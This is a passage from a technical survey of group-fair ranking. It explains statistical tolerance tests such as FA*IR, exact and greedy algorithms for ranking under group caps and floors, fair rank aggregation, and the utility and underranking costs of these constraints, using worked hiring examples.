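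Modelling each place as a coin toss ignores the limited number of protected candidates in the pool. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin toss with a random draw from the actual pool, without replacement. If three of ten applicants are protected, the chance that one of them takes first place is 3/10 under both models. Once one protected and one other applicant have places, the chance for third place is 2/8 under the new model and still 3/10 under the coin model.

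Draws from a finite pool stay closer to the expected count than coin flips do, because every protected candidate who misses an early place remains available for a later one. The difference becomes noticeable when the list takes more than about a tenth of the pool. If 120 people, 60 from each group, compete for 100 places, the minimum number of protected candidates is 44 under the coin-flip model and 47 under draws from the pool.

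Overlapping prefixes make an exact correction impractical for this model, so Cartier van Dissel and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They shuffle the pool many times and record the smallest probability the test gives at any prefix of each shuffled list. They then set α_c to the 10th percentile of these minimums. They tried the method on students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In one cohort, women were over-represented in most of the ranking, and all of them had appeared by about 70 per cent of the way down, leaving only men in the last places. The test that draws from the pool rejected this ranking as unfair, with an overall probability of 1.68 per cent, while the coin-based test accepted it.

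The draw from the pool favours proportional representation by default. To aim at another target, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give protected candidates a larger weight in the draw. With 30 protected candidates in a pool of 100 and a target of one half, the weight is 2.33, which makes the first place equally likely to go to either group. As the draw uses up the protected candidates, their expected share moves back towards 30 per cent. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues see this as an advantage because it avoids a bottom section made up entirely of one group, but it is a disadvantage for someone who wants equal representation throughout a long list, because the test's target gradually moves away from one half.

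### Several protected groups

Running the two-group test once for each protected group does not work. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) shows this with ten imaginary credit applicants. In score order, eight older white applicants come first, an older black applicant is ninth and a young white applicant is tenth. Older black and young white applicants are the protected groups, each with a minimum proportion of 0.3, so the test requires one of each by place 7, but only one person can have that place. If the test runs for young white applicants alone, it moves the young white applicant up to seventh, and the older black applicant drops from ninth to tenth.

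Merging the two groups into one with a minimum of 0.6 causes a different problem. Older black applicants take places 3, 5 and 7, and the first young white applicant appears at place 9, because the scores disadvantage young applicants more.

The 2022 method replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group. Several combinations of counts can then be equally acceptable, so there is no single minimum. With two protected groups, proportions of 1/3 each and α = 0.1, the first four places must contain at least two members of one protected group or one member of each. A list with two from the first group and none from the second may continue, but by place 5 it needs either a third from the first group or one from the second. A surplus in one group can make up for a shortfall in another only up to a point, because the die misses a given group six times in a row with a probability of 8.8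 per cent. Each protected group must therefore appear by place 6, however many members the other has. The acceptable combinations form a tree, which the system calculates in advance. Zehlike and colleagues found no formula for the correction with several groups, so they roll the die to generate many lists and adjust α_c until about a tenth of them fail.

By comparison, the smallest feasible count tolerance for three groups is 2/3. It requires at least one member of every group in the top 3, and a surplus from one group cannot make up for the absence of another.

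### Why chance grows with the square root of length

The FA\*IR minimum for p = 0.5, without the correction, is 3 at length 10, 44 at length 100 and 480 at length 1,000. These minimums are 2, 6 and 20 places below an equal share, so over these lengths the permitted shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the list length.

In a series of fair coin tosses, each toss moves the count of heads half a place up or down relative to its expected value. Moves in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total deviation typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Its standard deviation after i tosses is √i/2, which is 1.6 places at length 10, 5 at length 100 and 16 at length 1,000. With α = 0.1, the test tolerates about 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64 × √i places.

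A ranking that ignores group membership varies in the same way, even though nobody tosses a coin. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, proved this for two separate groups whose scores all come from the same continuous distribution. Sorting uses only the order of the scores, and with a common distribution every order of the candidates is equally likely. The expected number of places for a group is then k times its share of the pool. The probability that the group falls at least δ places short of that number is at most

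exp(−2(δ² − 1)/k).

The result holds for any δ of 2 or more and any k smaller than both groups. Because δ is squared in the bound and k is not, δ has to grow with the square root of k to keep the probability the same. Setting the bound to 0.1 gives δ = √(1 + 1.15k), which is 3.5 places at k = 10, 10.8 at k = 100 and 34 at k = 1,000.

These values are larger than the FA\*IR shortfalls because the formula gives an upper limit on the probability, not its exact value. For a shortfall of seven places in a hundred, the limit is 38 per cent, while the exact probability for a fair coin is 9.7 per cent. The formula shows how a tolerance should grow, but a designer who needs minimum counts should calculate them from the binomial distribution or the pool.

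The next table gives the percentage of coin-toss lists that break each rule when the rule is checked at a single length. The FA\*IR rows count only shortfalls of the protected group, and the other rows count departures in either direction.

| Rule, two groups | Allowed at 10 | Lists that break it | Allowed at 100 | Lists that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, s = 2 | 3 to 7 | 11% | 48 to 52 | 62% |
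| Proportion, e = 0.1 (or ratio, r = 0.2) | 4 to 6 | 34% | 40 to 60 | 4% |
| FA\*IR, α = 0.1, no correction | 3 or more | 5% | 44 or more | 10% |
| FA\*IR, corrected for 100 places | 2 or more | 1% | 40 or more | 2% |

If the slack is meant to allow for chance, a fixed count is too strict on long lists and a fixed proportion is too loose. In a list of 1,000, a proportion tolerance of 0.1 accepts a group with 400 places instead of 500. By the formula of Celis and colleagues, a ranking that ignores groups would fall that far short with a probability of at most two in a billion.

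The case for a chance-based tolerance depends on the conditions of the proof, however. If 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B, a ranking that ignores groups is expected to give B about 20 of the first 100 places. The FA\*IR test with p = 0.5 requires at least 44, so it would reject almost every such ranking. The allowance then simply loosens a quota and does not reflect what an impartial ranker might produce by chance. The same is true if the two groups' score distributions differ.

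Chance is also a poor explanation when the same shortfall keeps recurring. A list with three protected candidates out of ten passes the uncorrected test. Ten such lists contain 30 out of 100, and a fair coin gives 30 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about four times in 100,000. An employer who tests each list separately would miss the pattern.

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* gives a practical objection to variation of this size. Methods that choose lists at random and meet a representation target only on average typically miss it by about √k places on any one list. LinkedIn shows about ten candidates at a time, so the typical miss would be about √10 ≈ 3 places, which is too large for the list to be useful.

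### Blocks against prefixes

Many people read results a page at a time, so a designer may prefer a block rule in which each block is one page or browser window. Such a rule is easier to check than one that applies to every prefix, because each block can be checked separately.

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* gives a short proof that a block rule can be chosen so that any list following it violates a given prefix rule by at most one place. The proof divides any list that meets the prefix rule into consecutive pairs of places and uses the number of places each group holds in each pair as the block rule. Any other list that follows this block rule has the same group counts as the original at every even length. At an odd length the last pair is only half complete, so each group's count can differ by at most one.

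This proof covers only blocks of two places. Longer blocks allow larger imbalances. On a page of ten with five places for each group, the first five names may all come from group A, while the strictest prefix rule would allow at most three.

Tolerances inside blocks also add up. If every page of ten may hold 4 to 6 members of each group, a list could give group A six places on every page, and A would then have 60 of the first 100 places. The tolerance of one place per page thus allows A's proportion to deviate by 0.1 over the whole list. A prefix rule with s = 1 would limit A to 51 of those 100 places. A block rule with slack therefore suits readers who each look at one page, but a designer who also cares about the complete list should add a prefix rule at the page ends.

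### What each choice assumes and who should make it

Under a fixed count, a missing place is equally serious wherever it occurs. This is reasonable for a short interview list, where each place is one person's opportunity. Under a fixed proportion, what matters is the group's share, which makes more sense for a large intake of students than for a screen of ten names. A chance-based tolerance requires no remedy for a shortfall that a fair process could easily have produced, so someone must define that process.

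FA\*IR cannot supply that judgment. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the algorithm cannot tell whether a group's low position has appropriate grounds. They expect the user to know already that the grounds are not appropriate, and to provide p. They used α = 0.1 in their experiments, but nothing in the method makes that value right for a hiring decision. α is also easy to misread, because a larger value gives a stricter rule. With ten places and p = 0.5, α = 0.01 requires one protected candidate, α = 0.1 requires three and α = 0.2 requires four.

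Whoever answers for the outcome, such as an employer, an admissions office or a legislator, should make the decision in numbers of people on a list of the length that readers will see. A hiring manager can defend or reject "at least four of the first ten", but not a significance level of 0.0207, whose effect on the first ten places changes with the length of the list behind them. Cotter and colleagues argue similarly for constraints over penalties, which lower a model's score when it misses a goal. A constraint means the same thing however many other goals the model has, whereas the weights of several penalties can interact in unexpected ways.

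An engineer can then choose the formula that reproduces those numbers, check that the pool can supply them, and publish the resulting table of minimum counts. The statistical tests remain useful for auditing. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues suggest using theirs to check whether a proposed quota is a plausible result of fair random selection. An employer could then see how far the quota departs from what would be expected by chance.

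## Computing the best list within the tolerance

Once a designer has set each group's cap and floor at every length, many lists still comply, and the system must find the one with the highest utility. Trying every possible list soon becomes impractical, since there are 665,280 ways to fill six ranked places from twelve applicants.

Celis and colleagues write a list as an assignment matrix, a table x with a row for each item in the pool and a column for each place. The entry x(a, j) is 1 if item a holds place j, and 0 otherwise. A second table, W, gives the value of each item in each place. For DCG, W(a, j) is the item's score times the weight of place j. The task is to maximise the sum of W(a, j) × x(a, j) over the whole table, under these conditions:

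- Every column contains exactly one 1, because one item fills each place.
- Every row contains at most one 1, because an item appears at most once.
- For every group and every i from 1 to k, the number of 1s in the group's rows and the first i columns lies between the group's floor and its cap at length i.

Without the last condition, this is the assignment problem, and with DCG values, sorting by score solves it. The caps and floors make the problem harder because whether an item can take a place depends on which items hold the places above it.

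### The greedy method

If the groups do not overlap and the rule consists only of caps, a greedy method finds the best list. It fills the places from the top, each with the highest-scoring remaining item whose group is still below its cap for the list up to that place. The table shows its choices in the running example.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each group, d = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
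| Choice, d = 1 | A 100 | B 90 | A 95 | B 83 | A 92 | B 78 |
| Cap on each group, d = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Choice, d = 2 | A 100 | A 95 | B 90 | A 92 | B 83 | A 88 |

With d = 1, group A may hold only one of the first two places, so the applicant with 95 points cannot take place 2 despite having the best remaining score. That place goes to the best member of group B, with 90 points, and the applicant with 95 takes place 3. The result is A B A B A B. With d = 2, group A may hold both of the first two places but not the first three, so the result is A A B A B A. With d = 3, the method returns the score order, A A A B A B.

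The method can run out of eligible items. If only two people from group B had applied and d = 1, it would produce A B A B A and then stop, because nobody from B remains and a fourth A would exceed the cap of three. Celis and colleagues proved that the method stops early only when no complete list can meet the caps.

The method is fast because it keeps each group's items in a separate list, sorted by score, and compares only the first remaining item in each list. With n items in the pool, g groups and k places, the work grows in proportion to n + kg. Filling 100 places from 10,000 sorted items in five groups takes about 10,500 basic steps.

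### Why the greedy list is the best one

The proof relies on the values in W having the Monge property, which means that for any two items and any two places, giving the better item the higher place is worth at least as much as the reverse. DCG has this property because the difference in value between the two arrangements is the difference in scores times the difference in position weights, and neither factor is negative. For example, if applicants with 100 and 95 points fill places 1 and 3, the better order is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 more.

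Members of the same group should appear in score order. Swapping two of them leaves every group count unchanged, so it cannot break a cap, and putting the higher-scoring one first never lowers the utility. For the same reason, a group that holds three places should fill them with its three highest-scoring members.

The second part of the proof compares the greedy list with any other list that meets the caps, at the first place where they differ. For example, with d = 2, A B A A B A also meets the caps but differs from the greedy list at place 2. It has the applicant from B with 90 points there and the applicant from A with 95 points at place 3. Exchanging the two raises the utility by 5 × 0.131, about 0.65, and gives the greedy list, A A B A B A. The exchange respects A's caps because the greedy list also has a second A at place 2, and it respects B's caps because a member of B moves down.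 In general, repeating such exchanges turns any list that meets the caps into the greedy one without lowering the utility.

The theorem covers only caps because the exchange moves a member of B down the list, which could break a floor for B. With two groups, this restriction doesn't matter, since a cap on A is also a floor for B. It also doesn't matter when the rounded cap ⌈i/g⌉ applies at every length i, because these caps imply the floors for any number of groups.

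Celis and colleagues also proved that a linear programme gives the exact answer in this case. A linear programme maximises a sum under linear conditions, and standard software solves it quickly. However, it allows fractions, so it might place half of one applicant and half of another in the same place, which would make the list useless. In one of their examples, four items compete for four places, and a group of two items may hold only one of the first two places. A table made entirely of halves and zeros is one of the extreme points of the permitted region, where this kind of software looks for its answer. Under the Monge property, shifting a small fraction of the better item up and of the worse item down improves on such a table, so some table of zeros and ones is always among the best solutions.

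### Network flow for caps and floors together

With three or more groups and a tolerance above the minimum, meeting the caps no longer guarantees meeting the floors. Suppose there are three groups, s = 1, and group C has the lowest scores. The caps at lengths 1 to 5 are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so the greedy method starts with A B A B. This list meets every cap, but C has none of the first four places. Its exact share is 1.33, so it falls short by more than the tolerance of 1.

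Celis and colleagues solve the problem with caps and floors by turning it into a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to send a given quantity through a network of pipes with limited capacity. In their network, each unit of flow is one item, and each group has its own vertical pipe with a level for each place in the list. A unit enters at the bottom, rises to the level of its place and leaves through an outlet shared by all the groups, which accepts only one unit. In a list of six, a member of group B in place 4 therefore passes levels 6, 5 and 4.

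The number of units passing level i in B's pipe is the number of places B holds among the first i, so the pipe's capacity at that level is B's cap. The cost of each step up is minus the utility gained by moving one place higher. For the applicant with 90 points, entering at place 6 adds a utility of 90 × 0.356, and the steps to places 5 and 4 add 90 × 0.031 and 90 × 0.044. The total is 90 × 0.431 = 38.8, the applicant's contribution to DCG in fourth place. The minimum-cost flow therefore gives the list with the highest utility.

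To impose a floor of two at a level, the method attaches a very large bonus to the first two units of flow that pass through it. The bonus exceeds any possible gain in utility, so the minimum-cost flow meets every floor if any list can. Because the capacities are whole numbers, the solution consists of whole units and no applicant is split between places.

The number of steps grows roughly with k² × n × log n. Only the k best members of each group can appear on the list, so the system can discard the rest first. In the earlier example, with 100 places and five groups, this leaves 500 items, and k² × n is five million. That is much more than 10,500 steps but still manageable. Celis and colleagues left open whether some method can handle caps and floors together almost as quickly as the greedy method handles caps.

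### Dynamic programming

Another exact method records the best utility for each combination of group counts. Let D(a, b) be the highest utility of the first a + b places of a compliant list when they hold a members of group A and b members of group B. The last of these places holds either the a-th best member of A or the b-th best member of B. The method therefore computes D(a, b) from D(a − 1, b) and D(a, b − 1), and excludes every combination that breaks a cap or a floor.

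In the running example with d = 2, D(2, 0) is 100 + 0.631 × 95 = 159.9, and D(1, 1) is 100 + 0.631 × 90 = 156.8. There are two ways to reach two As and one B:

- adding B's best applicant to the first list gives 159.9 + 0.5 × 90 = 204.9;
- adding A's second-best applicant to the second list gives 156.8 + 0.5 × 95 = 204.3.

So D(2, 1) is 204.9, and the list begins A A B. Setting d = 1 rules out (2, 0), so only the second way remains and the list begins A B A. With d = 2, there are 15 permitted combinations of counts up to length six, compared with 36 complete orders of the groups.

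Unlike the greedy and flow methods, this one also works when groups overlap. The system then counts types instead of groups, where a type is a full set of memberships, such as "woman over 50". The number of possible combinations of counts grows very quickly with the number of types. The method suits sex and two age bands, which give four types and about 316,000 combinations for a list of fifty places. Adding another attribute with two values doubles the number of types to eight and raises the number of combinations to about 1.9 billion.

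### Items that belong to several groups

Overlapping groups make the problem hard in general, because finding even one compliant list may require searching through many incompatible choices. Suppose a conference allows at most one speaker from any country, university or research field. To fill a programme of twenty speakers, it needs twenty candidates, no two of whom share any of these three attributes. This is an example of hypergraph matching, an NP-hard problem that Celis and colleagues used to prove their hardness result for three or more attributes. They left the case of two attributes open.

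The problem stays hard even if the list may exceed its caps by a constant factor. For any such factor, it is NP-hard to distinguish a problem with a compliant list from one in which every list exceeds some cap by more than that factor. These are worst-case results, and they depend on there being many different groups, such as all the countries and universities in the conference example. They do not rule out an exact answer for a recruiter who balances sex and two age bands, because there are only four types of candidate.

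For larger problems, Celis and colleagues offer an approximate method. It lists every pairing of an item with a place, from the most valuable to the least, and accepts each pairing that breaks no cap. A second pass fills any gaps with items that meet the caps when counted separately from those already placed. If each item has at most Δ attributes, each accepted pairing displaces at most Δ + 2 pairings of the best list, namely one for the same item, one for the same place and one for each attribute. The final list therefore has at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible utility.

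This guarantee is weak for equal representation. With three attributes, it ensures only a fifth of the best utility. Each of the two passes may use up the full cap, so a group may get twice its permitted number of places. With a cap of five places out of ten, one group could fill the whole list. The method also requires the abundance condition, which the rounded cap for two groups does not meet. A designer with overlapping groups and short lists would do better to use the dynamic programme or general integer programming software.

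### DetGreedy and its variants

Geyik and colleagues wanted methods that engineers could easily explain and build into a working search system. Their simplest is DetGreedy, which LinkedIn chose for its own recruiter search. It uses LinkedIn's floors and caps, each group's exact share rounded down and up. At each place, DetGreedy follows two steps:

1. If any group would fall below its floor at this length, take the best remaining candidate from those groups.
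2. Otherwise, take the best remaining candidate from the groups that are still below their caps.

The first step checks only the current place, so two groups can become due at the same time. Geyik and colleagues give an example with four groups, whose best candidates score between 0.1 and 0.4.

| Group | Target share | Best score | Floor at place 2 | Floor at place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
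| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

No floor applies at the first two places, so DetGreedy takes D and then C. At place 3, the floors require both A and B, but only one fits, so the other misses its floor. A list that meets every floor must include A or B in the first two places.

They proved that this cannot happen with two or three groups. With three, suppose that A and B both become due at the next place. For each, its shortfall from its exact share plus its target share must then be at least 1, so the two sums total at least 2. But the combined shortfall of A and B equals C's surplus, which C's cap keeps below 1. The target shares of A and B would therefore have to add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

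Equal targets also prevent the problem, whatever the number of groups. The rounded cap gives every group one place in each block of g places, so only one group can be due at the end of a block. DetGreedy then produces the same list as the greedy method with caps. With a wider tolerance, the same two-step procedure can fail. Suppose there are five groups and s = 2, and every member of A outscores every member of B, and so on down to E. The procedure starts with A A B B A B C C C A, which meets every cap and floor up to length 10. At length 11, every group must have at least one place, but D and E have none and only one of them can take position 11. Compliant lists exist, since the groups could take turns, and the flow method would find the best one.

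Two of the variants reduce the risk by looking further ahead. When no group is due, DetCons takes a candidate from the eligible group whose floor will rise soonest. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, the targets are 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, and the groups hold five, three and one of the first nine places. At place 10, the first and third groups are eligible. The first needs its next member by place 11 and the third by place 14, so DetCons chooses the first. DetRelaxed calculates the same deadlines but rounds them up to whole places, so deadlines of 2.5 and 2.86 both become 3, and it then chooses the tied group with the better candidate. With equal targets, all the eligible groups have the same deadline, so DetRelaxed makes the same choices as DetGreedy.

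DetCons and DetRelaxed have also been proven safe only for up to three groups. Geyik and colleagues tested them on a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. Neither variant broke a floor, while DetGreedy broke more as the number of groups grew. This is strong evidence that both variants are safe for the kinds of target the simulation generated, but it does not rule out rare failures.

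DetConstSort is the only member of the family with a proof for any number of groups. It adds a candidate only when some group's floor rises, and records the latest place that candidate may hold. The new candidate moves up past lower-scoring candidates as long as each of them stays within its own latest place. In the four-group example, A and B must each have a member by place 3, a second by place 5 and a third by place 8. DetConstSort therefore starts with B A B A B A, if the later members of A and B score below 0.1 and are added from best to worst. At length 10, C and D must each have a member. D's candidate has the highest score and can move up to place 1, because everyone else can drop one place and still be within their latest place. C's candidate can move up only to place 6, because the candidate in place 5 is already at their latest place. The result is D B A B A C B A B A, which meets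 every floor.

The proof is a counting argument. The floors at length i add up to at most i, so there is always room for every candidate who is due. The proof shows only that the list meets the floors, not that it has the highest possible utility. In the simulations, DetGreedy had the highest utility, so a designer with many unequal groups has to choose between higher utility and guaranteed floors.

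### Merging several judges' rankings

A hiring panel may produce several rankings of the same people instead of one set of scores. Rank aggregation combines them into a single ranking that is as close as possible to all of them. A common measure of closeness is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of people that two rankings put in opposite orders. Fair rank aggregation looks for the ranking with the smallest total distance among those that meet the group constraint.

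With one judge, the problem is to find the compliant ranking closest to the judge's. Chakraborty and colleagues solve it exactly in *Fair Rank Aggregation* for a rule that applies only at place k. Their method takes each group's best members up to its floor, fills the remaining places in the judge's order without exceeding any group's cap, and keeps everyone else in the original order. If the rule in the running example requires three places for each group at length 6, the result is A A A B B B. This reverses three pairs, because the A applicant with 88 points drops behind two members of B and the A applicant with 80 drops behind one.

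They extended the method to rules that apply at the end of each block, starting with the longest prefix and working up the list. Ando and Yokoi found a gap in the proof. The proof swaps two items to bring a list closer to the judge's ranking, but such a swap can break the rule for a shorter prefix. In their example, the judge's order is a1, a2, b1, b2, c, and a list may have at most one member of group a in the top two and two in the top four. The list a1, c, b1, b2, a2 complies, but swapping c and a2, as the proof does, would put both members of group a in the top two. The method is still correct, and Ando and Yokoi proved it in a different way.

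The proof covers a wider class of rules, described with matroids. In a matroid, which is a collection of permitted sets, some member of a larger set can always be added to a smaller one to give another permitted set. This property makes greedy selection safe. When rules apply at several prefix lengths, any item the greedy method admits to a short prefix must also enter every longer one. The rules can include quotas for continents and for the countries within them, or a requirement that the top k people can fill a given set of posts. For two equal groups with d = 1, this condition on prefixes holds at every length. In the running example, the ranking closest to the score order then begins A B A B A B, like the list with the highest utility, and reverses six pairs.

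Ando and Yokoi also show that greedy methods can miss the best ranking when the matroids do not fit together. Their example has twelve items and rules for the prefixes of length 6 and 8. They tried two natural greedy methods, one working from the shorter prefix to the longer and the other in reverse. Both gave a ranking at distance 21 from the original, while the best ranking is at distance 20.

Without the constraint, combining two judges' rankings is easy because either judge's own ranking is optimal. Each pair on which they disagree adds exactly one to the total distance, whichever way it is ordered. Once a rule limits the top k, both judges' rankings may violate it, and Ando and Yokoi proved that finding the best compliant ranking is NP-hard for two judges or any larger fixed number. Researchers therefore look for approximate methods with a guaranteed factor, where a factor of 2 means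 that the total distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

The simplest method finds the compliant ranking closest to each judge's ranking and keeps the one with the smallest total distance to all the judges' rankings. That total is at most 3 times the minimum for any compliant ranking. The judge nearest to the best compliant ranking is no further from it than the average judge is, so that judge's closest compliant ranking is at most two average distances from the best one. Replacing the best ranking with this one therefore adds at most two average distances for each judge, which at most triples the total. *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025) objects that the result reflects a single judge's preferences. Its own method uses all the rankings to choose the top k, then orders the top k and the remainder separately with an existing method for unconstrained aggregation.

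The new method chooses people by their average place across the judges, subject to the floors and caps. Suppose the top two must include one member of each group, and three judges rank two As and two Bs as follows.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B2 | B1 |
| 3 | B1 | A1 | A2 | B2 |

The average places are 1.67 for A1, 2 for A2, 2.67 for B1 and 3.67 for B2, so the top two under the constraint are A1 and B1. Two of the three judges prefer A1 to B1, and all three prefer A2 to B2, so the final ranking is A1, B1, A2, B2. Its total distance is 5, the lowest possible under the constraint. The unconstrained ranking A1, A2, B1, B2 has a total distance of 4.

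The guaranteed factor is 2 + ε, for any small positive ε chosen in advance. In the paper's experiments, the results were almost always very close to the best possible. For rules at several lengths, the same paper gives a method with a factor of 2.881. It works for any definition of fairness, as long as some method can find the compliant ranking closest to a single judge's. Ando and Yokoi extended both results to matroid rules, with 2 + ε for a rule at one length and 2.881 for rules at several.

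The problem becomes easier under a different measure, Spearman's footrule, which adds up the number of places that each item moves. Putting a person in place j adds the total distance between j and the places the judges gave that person, whoever holds the other places. This is the assignment problem again, with distances to minimise instead of utilities to maximise. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, used this to find the first exact method for a merged top-k list with a floor and a cap for each group at place k. They proved that the linear programme always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. The list ends at the place where the rule applies, which avoids the fractional tables that can arise when a list continues past it.

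For a complete ranking, extending the best top-k list by a second assignment guarantees a factor of 2, where the previous best was 3. A refined version of the method was tested on seven users' rankings of 268 films in eight genres, with each genre's share of the pool as its target. Its total distance was within 2 to 3 per cent of the optimum, and 13 to 15 per cent lower than with the simple method based on one judge. On rankings of American football players by 25 experts, its total distance was at most 1 per cent above the optimum. Both methods apply the rule only at place k. For rules at several lengths, the guarantee remains 2.881 under Kendall tau.

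## What a tighter tolerance costs

If every score measures an item's quality correctly, a constraint on group counts can only rule out lists. The best remaining list can therefore at most match the utility of ranking by score, and any shortfall is due to the constraint. In the running example, the shortfall is small.

| Rule | Best list | Sum of scores | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or d = 3 | A A A B A B | 548 | 308.3 | 1 |
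| d = 2 | A A B A B A | 548 | 308.0 | 0.999 |
| Three places each, at place six only | A A A B B B | 538 | 304.6 | 0.988 |
| d = 1 | A B A B A B | 538 | 303.4 | 0.984 |

With d = 2, the same six applicants stay on the list and only their order changes, which lowers DCG by 0.3 points. Requiring equal numbers from A and B in the top six replaces the A applicant who scored 88 with the B applicant who scored 78, which lowers DCG by 3.7 points. The rule with d = 1 makes the same replacement and also has to balance the shorter prefixes, which lowers DCG by 4.9 points in total. Balancing the shorter prefixes, which protects readers who stop early, therefore accounts for about a quarter of the loss at d = 1.

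The groups' scores are close in this pool. If every score in group B were 20 points lower, its best applicant would score 70, and without a constraint group A would take all six places. The table gives the DCG of the best list for each pool.

| Gap tolerance d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCG, original scores | 303.4 | 308.0 | 308.3 | 308.3 | 308.3 | 308.3 |
| DCG, group B 20 points lower | 275.0 | 290.3 | 292.6 | 299.4 | 299.7 | 301.1 |
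| Loss, group B 20 points lower | 8.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0 |

### Why returns diminish

When the rule applies only at place six and utility is the sum of scores, each extra place for group A replaces the weakest B on the list with the strongest A not on it. In the second pool, starting from three places each, the first exchange replaces 58 points with 88, a gain of 30. The next replaces 63 with 80, a gain of 17, and the last replaces 70 with 74, a gain of 4. The gains shrink because the A applicants still waiting get weaker while the B applicants still on the list get stronger.

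The same pattern holds for DCG with caps at every prefix, as long as the groups do not overlap and the designer raises all the caps by one place at a time, which means raising s by 1 or d by 2. The curve is concave, meaning each step adds no more than the one before. In the second pool, DCG rises from 275.0 at d = 1 to 292.6 at d = 3, 299.7 at d = 5 and 301.1 at d = 7, so the gains are 17.5, 7.2 and 1.4.

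The proof uses the network from the minimum-cost flow method, in which the caps are the capacities. Averaging the best flows for d = 1 and d = 5 gives a flow that respects the capacities for d = 3, because each of those capacities is the average of the other two. Its utility is also the average of theirs. This flow may split applicants in half, but with whole-number capacities some flow of whole units is always at least as good. The best list at d = 3 is therefore worth at least the average of the other two, which is 287.4 here, and the actual value is 292.6. If items can belong to several groups, the whole-unit step fails, because a split solution may beat every real list.

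Single steps in d do not follow this rule. In the second pool their gains are 15.2, 2.3, 6.8, 0.3 and 1.4 points, because successive steps alternately loosen the caps at even and odd lengths. A designer who compared only d = 2 and d = 3 would see a gain of 2.3 points and might conclude that more slack was worth little, although d = 4 adds another 6.8. It is safer to compare odd values of d with odd ones and even values with even ones, or to compute the whole curve from past searches, which takes little computation with the greedy method.

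### The worst case

How much utility can a constraint destroy? Suppose that a system selects k items from two groups, that no score is negative and that each group has enough members. Utility is the plain sum of scores, and each group may hold at most c = k/2 + s places, where c is a whole number. Let T be the total score of the k best items, and suppose that m of them come from group A, with m greater than c. (If neither group exceeds c, the constraint costs nothing.)

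To meet the constraint, keep the best c of the m items from A, keep every item from B, and fill the m − c empty places with further members of B. The best c of m items have at least c/m of the m items' total, the B items lose nothing, and the newcomers cannot lower the sum. The new total is therefore at least (c/m) × T. Since m is at most k, it is also at least

(c/k) × T = (1/2 + s/k) × T.

For a list of ten, the constraint keeps at least 50 per cent of the unconstrained list's total score with s = 0, 60 per cent with s = 1 and 70 per cent with s = 2. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because if every A scores 1 and every B scores 0, the best permitted list scores k/2 + s and the unconstrained list scores k. With g groups and only caps, the same steps give a guaranteed share of 1/g + s/k.

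Real pools are rarely that extreme. The loss comes only from the items that the constraint removes, which are the weakest from group A and hold at most a share 1/2 − s/k of the total score. If each replacement scores at least 80 per cent as much as the item it replaces, the loss is at most a fifth of that share, or 10 per cent with s = 0. In the second pool, equality at place six leaves 478 of 529 points, a loss of 9.6 per cent.

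A similar bound holds for DCG under the strictest rule, d = 1. Suppose each successive pair of places goes to the best remaining member of each group, with the better of the two first. At least three of the five best items in the pool must belong to the same group, so the item that opens the third pair is at least as good as the fifth-best item. The same argument applies to every pair, so no odd place gets a worse item than it has in score order. The odd places hold at least 57 per cent of the score-ordered list's DCG in a list of six and at least 55 per cent in a list of ten, so the constraint can lower DCG by at most 43 and 45 per cent respectively.

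The same question arises in electing committees. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) defines the price of diversity as the value of the best committee divided by the value of the best committee that meets the diversity rules. In general this ratio has no upper limit, because a rule can force the worst candidates onto the committee. For a balanced committee, with equal numbers from two groups, the paper gives an upper bound of 2, which corresponds to the guarantee of one half above.

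The result holds for sums of scores and for any other measure of value in which an extra member never lowers the total and adds no more to a larger committee than to a smaller one. One example is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which judges a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member, so a second member with the same supporters adds little.

The printed proof needs a small repair. It relies on the best half-sized set from the majority group having at least half of the committee's value, which is false if the few minority members are the valuable ones. The other half of the committee also fits into some balanced committee, because neither group has more members in it than half the total seats. The values of the two halves add up to at least the value of the whole committee, so one of them has at least half of that value, and filling the empty seats cannot reduce it.

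Bredereck and colleagues warn that "price" is a technical term here, since the measure of value leaves out many benefits of a diverse committee. They also show that repeatedly adding the most valuable pair, with one member from each group, gives a balanced committee with at least 63 per cent of the value of the best one.

### The cost to individuals

A ranking can lose little utility overall while one person drops many places. If fifty people from group A score 90 and fifty from group B score 89.9, alternating the groups hardly changes the DCG, but the last person from group A falls from place 50 to place 99. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) measure this effect in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*. A ranking has underranking γ if no item's place is more than γ times its place in score order. In the running example, the applicant with 92 points falls from third to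 fifth place with d = 1, a factor of 1.67, and to fourth with d = 2, a factor of 1.33. Nobody else falls by a larger factor.

Every group constraint has a smallest underranking that it can guarantee for all pools. Suppose that the n best items all belong to group A and that a proportion tolerance e lets A hold at most a share 1/2 + e of the places. The last of these n items cannot appear before the list is long enough for A to hold n places, which takes n/(1/2 + e) places. Its underranking is therefore at least

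1/(1/2 + e),

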